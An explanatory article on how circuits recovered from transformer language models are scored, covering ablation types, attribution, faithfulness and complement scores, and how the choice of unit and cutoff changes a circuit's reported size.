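# How Circuits Recovered from Neural Networks Are Scored

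## What a circuit is and what its score measures

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers claim is responsible for one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to turn the arithmetic inside a trained network into steps a person can follow. Engineers can read every number in a language model and still not know which ones make it finish a given sentence correctly. A circuit is a proposed answer for one kind of sentence. Its scores measure how the behaviour changes when an experimenter disables everything else in the network, and how it changes when the experimenter disables the circuit.

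The term "circuit" goes back to *Zoom in* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that networks contain meaningful features (properties of the input that the network represents internally) and that interpretable circuits connect them. Later researchers extended the term to cover connections between a model's components, whether or not anyone can say what each component represents, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

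### The transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads that list and adds something to it. Leaving out some details, the update at layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here a is the output of the attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. f is the output of a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

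Since each layer only adds, a head in layer 9 receives the sum of everything that earlier heads and MLPs wrote. This gives a graph in which each head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from a node to every later node that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. There are so many edges because each head reads its input separately as query, key and value, and each of these has its own edge from every earlier node. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that connects the input to the output. The same definition applies when researchers use whole layers, single neurons or learned features as nodes.

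### One sentence as a test case

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, the task that most of this literature uses as its example. In the wording of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same sentence as its test case because the right answer is a single token and an experimenter can freely vary the names and the template.

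The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zero means that the model has no preference between them, and a negative value means that it prefers "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49% because the model also assigned probability to other words, which the logit difference ignores. The score therefore measures how well a circuit chooses between the two names, and barely reflects the separate behaviour of deciding that a name should come next.

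The experiment also needs a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed version of the original that has a different correct answer. Tigges and colleagues use "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. Only one word has changed, so any node whose output differs between the two runs must be responding, directly or indirectly, to who gives the drink.

Patching doesn't detect nodes that do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of prompts about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Comparing the two finds the parts of the model that process the person but misses any part that only registers that the answer is a country. In the name task, making Mary the giver instead of John shows where the model keeps the indirect object and its position, while replacing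 every name with a new one finds all the relevant parts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

### Ablation

To ablate a node, the experimenter runs the model on the normal prompt, replaces that node's output with another value, and lets everything downstream compute with the replacement. Three kinds of replacement are common.

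Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a node's output with zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later nodes may depend on an earlier node's usual output as a constant background, and removing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation.

Mean ablation replaces the node's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names. An average over ordinary prompts would have preserved the useful information that some name occurs twice.

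Counterfactual ablation, which many papers call resample ablation or activation patching, replaces a node's activation with the value it takes on the counterfactual prompt, so the substitute is an activation the network actually produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that averaging the effects of many such substitutions differs from mean ablation, which substitutes a single average activation, and that the two can give different results in a nonlinear network.

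A head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence contributes nothing after zero ablation. After mean ablation over the three-name prompts, it still contributes the general information that a name belongs there, without favouring either candidate. After counterfactual ablation, it writes "John", which removes support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one. Scores therefore depend on the kind of ablation, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

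Edges allow a finer cut. Overwriting a node's output changes the input of every later node that reads it, while ablating one edge, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) spells out, changes it for a single receiver. Hanna and colleagues carry this out for a whole circuit at once. They first run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every node's output, z′. Then they run it on the normal prompt and assemble the input of each node v from its incoming edges:

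input to v = sum over edges u → v of [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

The switch i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. The value z(u) comes from the current run, so it may already reflect substitutions made earlier in the network. Setting every switch to 1 gives the ordinary run on the normal prompt, and setting every switch to 0 gives the run on the counterfactual prompt.

### Estimating importance and testing a circuit

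In principle, ablation could also find the circuit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines a node's effect as the metric with that node overwritten minus the metric on the untouched run. A researcher could measure this for every part in turn and keep the parts with large effects. For the edges of GPT-2 small, this would take 32,491 runs per prompt, and bigger models have more edges and slower runs.

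Most researchers estimate the effect of ablating each node instead of performing every ablation. An attribution score is the change that ablation would make in a node's output, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output. For example, if the counterfactual value would lower a head's output by 2 units, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 per unit of output at its current value, the estimated effect is −0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every node in the graph.

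The estimate is a linear extrapolation, but networks are nonlinear, so a node that matters a great deal can score near zero if the gradient is near zero at its normal value. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient at several points between the counterfactual and the normal input, a technique called integrated gradients. Their circuits are at least as faithful as those from the single gradient. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead compute attribution on a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen into linear ones. They run the final tests on the original model.

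That last precaution would be worth taking even if the estimates were exact, because attribution rates parts one at a time, while a circuit is a claim about many parts together. If two heads can each supply "Mary" without the other, ablating either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name. Both heads therefore rank last and a cutoff discards them, but the answer disappears when both are gone. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally write the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

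Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which usually change one component at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory ones, which change many at once to test a finished hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues use both. They first rank all edges by a gradient-based estimate to propose a circuit. They then score circuits by ablation, searching for the smallest set of edges that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when every edge outside the set carries counterfactual values.

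### Two scores on one scale

Write m for the metric, here the logit difference averaged over a set of prompts. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the empty circuit, meaning the model with every node ablated. m(C) is then the logit difference that remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. In the form that Marks and colleagues gave it,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

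The complement score puts the ablated circuit in place of C. The experimenter leaves the rest of the network alone, disables the circuit, and measures what is left:

complement score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

An invented example needs four runs.

| Run | Symbol | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | m(M) | 4 |
| Everything ablated | m(∅) | −1 |
| Circuit alone | m(C) | 3.2 |
| Circuit ablated, rest intact | m(M∖C) | 0.5 |

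The gap in score between the empty circuit and the full model is 4 − (−1) = 5. The circuit alone covers 3.2 − (−1) = 4.2 of that gap, so its faithfulness is 4.2 / 5 = 0.84. With the circuit ablated, the rest of the network covers 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, so the complement score is 1.5 / 5 = 0.30. The ideal is 1 for faithfulness and 0 for the complement score.

Subtracting m(∅) gives the fully ablated model a score of zero. Without the subtraction, the circuit would score 3.2 / 4 = 0.80, and a score of zero would mean only that the model favors neither name. The fully ablated model may do better or worse than that, depending on the substitute values. A counterfactual prompt that calls for John makes m(∅) negative, as in the example. Hanna and colleagues instead replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the two candidates about equally probable and m(∅) near zero.

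The two scores give separate information. If each node contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the scores would always sum to 1, because the circuit's share and the rest of the network's share would make up the whole distance. Here they sum to 1.14. The excess suggests overlap, meaning that the rest of the network can do part of the circuit's work. A sum below 1 would suggest that the circuit depends on parts outside it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which scores circuits by the probability of the right word, gives real examples of overlap. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of its 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a complement score of 0.2 or lower. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the model could still recover much of the prediction without that circuit.

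Faithfulness can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for a circuit that handles one kind of misleading sentence and 3.48 for another. Some nodes reduce the model's preference for its eventual answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. Both 0.20 and 3.48 therefore indicate a poor match to the full model.

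Mueller and colleagues adopted the faithfulness formula for their benchmark, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pair of measures from Marks and colleagues the standard protocol. Papers agree less on what to call the measures than on how to calculate them, so whether a high "completeness" score is good depends on the paper. Arora and colleagues use the name for the complement score, where 0 is perfect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it for a score where higher is better, and reports 0.998 for circuits whose ablation cut the model's accuracy to 0.44%.

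### Where the criteria come from

These measures are based on three criteria from Wang and colleagues. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does. It is complete if it contains all the nodes that the model uses for the task. It is minimal if it contains no nodes irrelevant to the task.

Their circuit had 26 attention heads and scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. They reported this as 87% of the model's performance, a ratio that does not subtract m(∅). To test completeness, they removed the same nodes from the circuit and the model and compared the two, repeating this for many sets of nodes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead follows other work in ablating the whole circuit once, on the grounds that too small a sample of subsets can mislead.

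Minimality is the criterion researchers apply least. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one. Many papers report the circuit's size instead, but a small circuit can still include components that contribute nothing.

### The order of decisions

Anyone who scores a circuit or reviews its scores has to settle which unit to count first, because every later number depends on it. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, which is 18% of the model's heads. They defined their nodes as pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit contains only 1.1% of those pairs.

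Attribution ranks nodes and edges by score, but the ranking has no natural cutoff, so researchers have to choose one and leave out everything that scores below it. The circuit's size therefore depends as much on the cutoff as on the model, and readers can't interpret the size unless the paper also states the cutoff.

A circuit can be tested only once it is clearly defined. The tests involve ablating everything outside the circuit, ablating the circuit itself, and checking whether any of its members are unnecessary. The results also need a comparison, such as a circuit that others have found for the same task, a second run of the same method, or a random set of equal size. *Sparse Transformer* includes a simple comparison with a random set. Ablating 11 randomly chosen neurons barely changed the right word's probability, giving a complement score of about 0.998, so the low scores of the paper's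 circuits are not merely the result of ablating a few neurons.

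## Choosing the unit in which a circuit is counted

Suppose a paper reports a circuit with 200 parts. If the parts are edges, the circuit is 0.6% of GPT-2 small. If they are attention heads, it is larger than the model, which has only 144. A size needs a unit, and a percentage also needs a stated whole. For GPT-2 small, the whole could be any of these:

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 |
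| Heads and MLPs | 156 |
| Heads, MLPs, input and output | 158 |
| Edges from one head to another | 28,512 |
| All edges | 32,491 |
| All edges, separately at each token position | about 593,000 on one version of the name task |

Papers differ even on the number of nodes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 156 components, while *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) gives 158 nodes for a graph with the same 32,491 edges. The two extra nodes are the embedded input and the final output.

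### Where the 32,491 edges come from

Mahale derives the edge count from the order in which the model computes. Number the layers from 0 to 11, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP. When layer b starts, the running list holds the embedded input and 13 outputs from every earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13b sources. Each head reads all of these sources three times. The query and key readings together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value reading determines what it copies from them. The MLP reads its sources once, and they include the 12 heads in its own layer. The output reads everything. With the sums running over the 12 layers,

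edges into heads = 12 · 3 · Σ (1 + 13b) = 36 · 870 = 31,320

edges into MLPs = Σ (13 + 13b) = 1,014

edges into the output = 1 + 13 · 12 = 157

and the total is 32,491. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reaches the same total by sorting the edges according to what they connect, and finds that 28,512 of them, or 88%, run from one head to another.

With a single input per head instead of three, the same model would have only 11,611 edges. Some researchers leave out parts of the graph. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers only connections between heads and uses a statistical test to select 1,051 of them. These are 3.7% of the head-to-head edges and 3.2% of all edges.

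Turning a published diagram into a list of edges takes further decisions, and different careful readers could arrive at very different counts. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) counts 262 edges in an earlier hand-made circuit for this task. The circuit's diagram put several heads or MLPs into one box. To get this count, the researchers connected MLPs within a box to each other but did not connect heads within a box. They also left out many connections into the queries of the middle-layer heads, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit.

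### Neurons, layer outputs and learned features

Heads and MLPs are large units, and many researchers want to know which part of an MLP does the work. An MLP computes in two steps. It first expands its input x into a longer vector h, applying a nonlinear function to each number separately, and then mixes those numbers back down to the width of the running list:

h = g(W_in x), m = W_down h

Newer models multiply two such expansions together, but the steps come in the same order. Arora and colleagues call h the MLP activations and m the MLP outputs.

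"Neuron" can mean an entry of m or of h. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, scores the entries of m by default and has an option for the entries of h, which are typically four times as numerous. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of any hidden vector. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches over whole blocks, heads and the neurons of both MLP steps at once, so its circuits can mix units of very different sizes.

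A third option is to count the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will have a clearer meaning than a neuron does.

Arora and colleagues compared these choices on subject-verb agreement in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. A typical prompt is "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". The counterfactual changes the subject to "secretary". For each of the benchmark's four sentence types, they ranked the nodes using 300 pairs of prompts and tested the result on 40 held-out pairs. They kept the highest-ranked nodes, mean-ablated all others, and repeated this at many circuit sizes. They compared the entries of the MLP activations, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and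 the running list, along with autoencoder features for all of these except the MLP activations.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with comparable scores. With integrated gradients as the ranking method, activation circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Switching to RelP, an attribution method that freezes the model's nonlinear steps, closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and a nearly perfect complement score. The hundredfold difference between activation and output circuits also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

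Their explanation is that the function g favours the neuron axes. ReLU, a simple example of such a function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, with one pointing along the vector, the same vector has coordinates (4.24, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3). Because the result depends on the axes, training may align useful quantities with individual neurons. The MLP outputs have no such preferred axes. The matrix W_down spreads each neuron's contribution over many output entries, so preserving one neuron's effect may require keeping many of those entries.

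Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. In support, they report that attribution scores for MLP activations have a wider spread and more extreme values, so it takes fewer nodes to reach the same total effect. The highest-scoring MLP outputs also cluster in the last two layers, while the activations are spread more evenly through the model. These statistics show that the effect is concentrated in fewer units, but not that the nonlinearity is the cause.

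### What to do with error terms and excluded neurons

An autoencoder never reproduces a vector exactly, and the difference is called the error term. Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, include an error term in the circuit as a node when its attribution score passes the threshold. Each error term then adds one to the count, just as a feature does, even though a feature is a single direction and an error term contains everything the autoencoder missed at that point in the model. Leaving error terms out gives a circuit made only of features, but the test then ablates whatever the autoencoder missed. Neuron circuits have no error terms because they use the model's own values.

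Autoencoders also make percentages hard to interpret, because whoever trains one chooses how many features it has. Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and found no significant difference in how many features a circuit needs. Switching to the larger autoencoder would therefore cut the percentage for a 100-feature circuit to about a quarter without improving the circuit.

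Manual exclusions also affect the count. In a case study with a cutoff set relative to the model's output, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many token positions, because they judged that these neurons carried no useful information about the task. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they report 257 neurons after this exclusion, and their diagram shows 23 chosen by hand for their meaningful descriptions. These choices are all reasonable for explaining a circuit, but a reader comparing circuit sizes needs to know which count a paper gives.

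### One scale for nodes, edges and neurons

Counting edges instead of nodes can change the apparent size of a circuit by orders of magnitude. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the agreement benchmark. Of the roughly 500,000 possible connections between these neurons, it took about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. A paper could describe this circuit as having at most 1,000 nodes or about 100,000 edges.

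Mueller and colleagues needed a common scale for their benchmark, MIB, which compares methods that select nodes, edges or neurons. They treat a node as equivalent to all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron as an equal fraction of its node. This gives the weighted edge count

|C| = sum over edges (u, v) in C of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

where N_u is the set of neurons in the sending node u and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. They then divide by the number of edges in the whole graph.

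Consider a graph with two nodes, A and B, and an output, O. It has three edges: A→B, A→O and B→O. A and B have four neurons each.

| Circuit | Calculation | Weighted count | Share of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges A→B and B→O, with all neurons | 1 + 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Node A | 1 + 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Node B | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| One neuron in A and two in B | 2 · 1/4 + 1 · 2/4 | 1 | 33% |
| Three neurons in A | 2 · 3/4 | 1.5 | 50% |

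The last two circuits both have three neurons, but the second is 50% larger on this scale because A has more outgoing edges than B. The imbalance is much greater in a real model such as GPT-2 small, whose graph has 32,491 edges. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, of which 396 go to head inputs, 12 to MLPs and one to the final output. A head in the last layer has only two, one to the MLP in its own layer and one to the output, so a first-layer head counts as much as about 200 last-layer heads.

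The scale depends on some debatable assumptions. It counts all of a node's outgoing edges, even if only one matters for the task. It also gives every edge the same weight and divides a node's weight equally among its neurons. The denominator in that division is typically the width of the residual stream, so anyone counting neurons in the longer vector of MLP activations has to adjust it. If the rule were extended to autoencoder features, each feature would count for less as the autoencoder grew wider.

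These assumptions affect the benchmark's results. Mueller and colleagues scored methods across a range of circuit sizes and found that node circuits did poorly, which they suggest is because including one node adds many edges to the count. The comparison shows that selecting edges allows a circuit with fewer edges, but it can't show that a list of edges is easier to understand than a list of nodes.

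### Counting token positions separately

A transformer applies the same heads and MLPs at every token, so a researcher can count a unit once in total or once per position. Arora and colleagues count it once per position. In their 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts as three nodes. The circuit therefore has fewer than 500 distinct neurons.

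Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, apply the same idea to edges. Their graph has a copy of each node at every position, and edges between positions to represent attention. On prompts where the indirect object comes first, GPT-2 small has an average of 593,474 edges in this graph, about 18 times the usual number. Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million. Longer prompts have more edges, so the total can differ between tasks in the same model.

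Counting an edge separately at each token position avoids two mistakes caused by summing its scores over all positions. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another sums to zero and looks irrelevant. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens sums to 3 and ranks above an edge that scores 2 at a single token, even though the second edge has the largest effect at any one token.

Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of letting opposite signs cancel on the name task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. The second mistake had a similar effect, 17.5% against 3.6%.

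On the Greater-Than task, position-specific circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, even though the full graph is much larger when edges are counted separately at each position. A circuit that ignores position has to keep an edge at every token or drop it entirely. In a 12-token prompt, an edge that matters at one token would bring 11 unnecessary copies. This saving exists only when the researcher counts every copy, so it would be a mistake to compare a position-specific circuit's size directly with a count out of 32,491.

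Prompts of different lengths complicate the method because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another have the same label. One edge between spans can then stand for several edges between tokens, and they report the average number of edges over all prompts. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so they split the name task into two datasets according to which name comes first.

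### One prompt or a whole task

A circuit may describe one prompt or a whole set, whatever its unit and however positions are treated. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues averaged the attribution scores over 300 pairs and selected one circuit per sentence type. The 257 neurons in the Dallas example come from a single prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for every prompt and groups similar circuits into families. Its comparison of circuits by their edges includes only edges that occur in at least one circuit in the dataset, so adding prompts can enlarge this set of edges even if the model stays the same.

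Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that the unit strongly affects the relation between prompt circuits and task circuits. They studied six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of nodes by attribution score, and the task circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLPs but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons, so the same 10% rule can keep 23 heads and MLPs or about 23,000 neurons.

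The coarser circuits were consistent partly because they contained much the same nodes whatever the task. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated another task's circuit. Ablating a neuron circuit damaged its own task far more than other tasks. A researcher who counts only heads and MLPs could therefore conclude that a model reuses one mechanism on every prompt, while one who counts neurons could conclude that each task has its own mechanism, which varies greatly from prompt to prompt.

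The choice between nodes and edges can mislead in a similar way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found in five models with tokens of different frequency. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different edges, but edges found for one frequency range also worked for the others, so these differences need not mean that rare tokens have a separate mechanism. The apparent specialisation was detectable only at the level of edges.

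## Setting a cutoff relative to the target output

After choosing a type of unit, researchers score every unit and set a minimum score for including it in the circuit. One option is to keep every node that contributes at least a fixed fraction of the output, such as 0.5%. This is easiest to interpret if the contributions add up to the output. Contributions computed from ordinary gradients don't, because neural networks are not linear, so researchers first change how they compute the gradients.

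### Freezing the model on one prompt

Arora and colleagues run the model on a prompt and treat some of its intermediate values as constants. In Llama 3, this affects three operations.

| Operation | What it does | What becomes a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Mixes information from earlier token positions | How much each position reads from each other position |
| Normalisation | Divides the running list of numbers by its overall size | The divisor |
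| SiLU, the nonlinear function in the MLP | Turns x into x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |

Freezing changes the gradients but not the output on this prompt, because the constants are the values the model used. For example, at x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.88 and SiLU gives 1.76. The true slope is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the function's output. With σ(x) frozen, the slope is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which matches the output.

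A node's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the target output with respect to that activation. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the node were ablated by setting its activation to zero, so a node that supports the output has a positive score. The calculation needs no counterfactual prompt.

A path's contribution works the same way. In a hypothetical network, neurons A and C feed neuron B, and A and B feed the output.

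| Connection | Sender's activation | Frozen slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C → B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B → output | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A → output | 3 | 1 | 3 |

B's activation is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the output is 8 + 3 = 11. The path A → B → output contributes the activation at its start multiplied by every slope along it, which is 3 · 0.5 · 4 = 6. A also contributes 3 directly, so its total score is 9.

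Arora and colleagues reach the same number by converting each edge into a flow, which is the part of the output that passes along that edge:

flow(s → t) = (v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s) / v_t · score(t)

Here v_s and v_t are the activations of the sending and receiving nodes. A supplies 1.5 of B's activation of 2, or 75%, and B's score is 8, so the flow from A to B is 6. The flow from C to B is 2, and the two flows add up to B's score. Dividing by v_t also corrects the sign. If B's activation were −2 and its slope to the output −4, its score would still be 8. An edge that pushed B further below zero would then raise the output despite its negative weight, and its flow would be positive.

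In a deep model, the gradient from one neuron to another includes routes through neurons in the layers between them. When scoring edges, Arora and colleagues block gradients through the MLPs in between, so that each edge's score measures only its direct effect. On the subject-verb agreement task, this produced better circuits than including the indirect routes or scoring edges with integrated gradients.

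The main drawback of freezing is that it hides what determines where the model attends. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also freeze attention, and one of their examples may show this problem. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", but "National" has very little influence on the output in their graph. They suggest the word mainly affects where the model attends. A node that matters only through its effect on attention scores zero, so lowering the cutoff won't bring it into the circuit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, accordingly call the direct effects in such graphs exact only for the given attention patterns and normalisation divisors.

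Freezing also doesn't beat ordinary gradients everywhere. Arora and colleagues tested it on the MIB benchmark, where they ranked edges between heads and MLPs and measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. Across five tasks, this error averaged 0.08 for frozen gradients, the same as for an ordinary single gradient, and 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients. Freezing does need less compute than integrated gradients. In the agreement experiments, it took one backward pass instead of ten.

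### Conservation and the half rule

In the small network, the scores of A and C add up to 9 + 2 = 11, which is the output. Just before the output, B's contribution of 8 and A's direct contribution of 3 also add up to 11. This property is called conservation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a system that traces circuits and describes them automatically, state it for a whole model. At any layer l,

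sum over positions t and dimensions d of [ h_d(l,t) · ∂M_k/∂h_d(l,t) ] = M_k

where h is the model's running list of numbers and M_k is the logit of token k. The sum has to include the entire list. The neurons of one MLP usually don't add up to the output, because some of the information bypasses that MLP. If a layer added a constant of its own, the sum would also fall short, because the constant would not come from any of the nodes.

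Gated MLPs need a correction. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the MLP's input:

h = s · g · u

Here g is the gate value, u is the other value, and s is the frozen σ. With s = 0.5, g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 4 · (0.5 · 3) = 6 for the route through g and 3 · (0.5 · 4) = 6 for the route through u. These sum to 12, twice the activation. The half rule divides the gradient by two at the multiplication, which leaves 3 for each route and a total of 6.

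Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule restores conservation. Without it, a path's contribution would double at each gated MLP, so a path through three of them would count eight times. Neurons in early layers would receive inflated scores because more MLPs lie between them and the output, and a cutoff set relative to the output would keep too many of them.

Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the credit, though. Freezing g as well and giving all 6 units to u would also conserve the total. In attention, which multiplies attention weights by the information at each position, freezing the weights likewise gives all the credit to the information. The equal split in the MLP is therefore a convention. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for both conservation and the complement score.

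### Keeping nodes above a fraction of the output

With scores defined this way, Arora and colleagues select the circuit for a prompt x by the rule

keep node v if score(v) ≥ τ · m(x)

where m(x) is the sum of the model's five highest logits and τ = 0.005. This is a relative threshold. If the five logits add up to 100, a neuron needs a score of at least 0.5.

They applied it to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct should answer with "Austin", and obtained the 257-neuron circuit discussed earlier. The 12 neurons excluded by hand come from 12 different layers. Each neuron counts once per token position, so excluding them could remove far more than 12 nodes.

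The researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and divided them into six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To check the labels, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. Scaling any one group other than "state" could change that answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. These experiments support the labels, but they don't test the 0.5% cutoff, because they can't show whether the other 234 neurons belong in the circuit or whether neurons just below the cutoff should have been included.

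*ADAG* uses the same rule by default, with the same five logits and the same τ. Neither paper justifies the value where it introduces the rule. *ADAG*'s graph for the Dallas question suggests that the cutoff is generous. It contains many weak groups of neurons with labels about other states, and removing them hardly affects the answer. For example, setting a group labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 96.1%. By contrast, removing "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 52.7%, and removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". A score above the threshold therefore does not guarantee a noticeable effect, although other neurons may compensate for a missing group.

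### What follows from the formula alone

The next three points are derivations from the published rule, not experimental results.

The cutoff depends on a quantity that has no effect on the model's predictions. A model turns its logits z into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i) / sum over j of exp(z_j)

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. But if c = 4, the sum of the top five logits rises by 20, for example from 100 to 120, which moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6. If the constant comes from outside the scored nodes, a neuron with a score of 0.55 drops out of the circuit even though the model behaves identically. If a neuron supplies the constant by raising every logit by 4, its score rises by 20, and it would enter the circuit without affecting any probability.

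Subtracting 20 from every logit would reduce the same sum to zero. The cutoff would then also be zero, so every node with a non-negative score would qualify. Measuring each logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary would remove this dependence on a constant added to every logit.

As printed, the rule also drops every node with a negative score whenever the target is positive, even if the node strongly opposes the output. It is unclear whether the circuits in the two papers really lack such nodes. The leading neurons listed for Arora and colleagues' 500-node agreement circuit include scores as low as −0.138, so at least that ranking must have used absolute values. They also rank edges by magnitude. *ADAG* reports groups of inhibitory neurons, and ablating one group raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. This doesn't prove that the circuit includes nodes with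 negative scores, because a neuron can lower the logit of "Austin" and still raise the sum of the five logits. Anyone reproducing these circuits needs to check whether the code compares the score or its absolute value with the cutoff.

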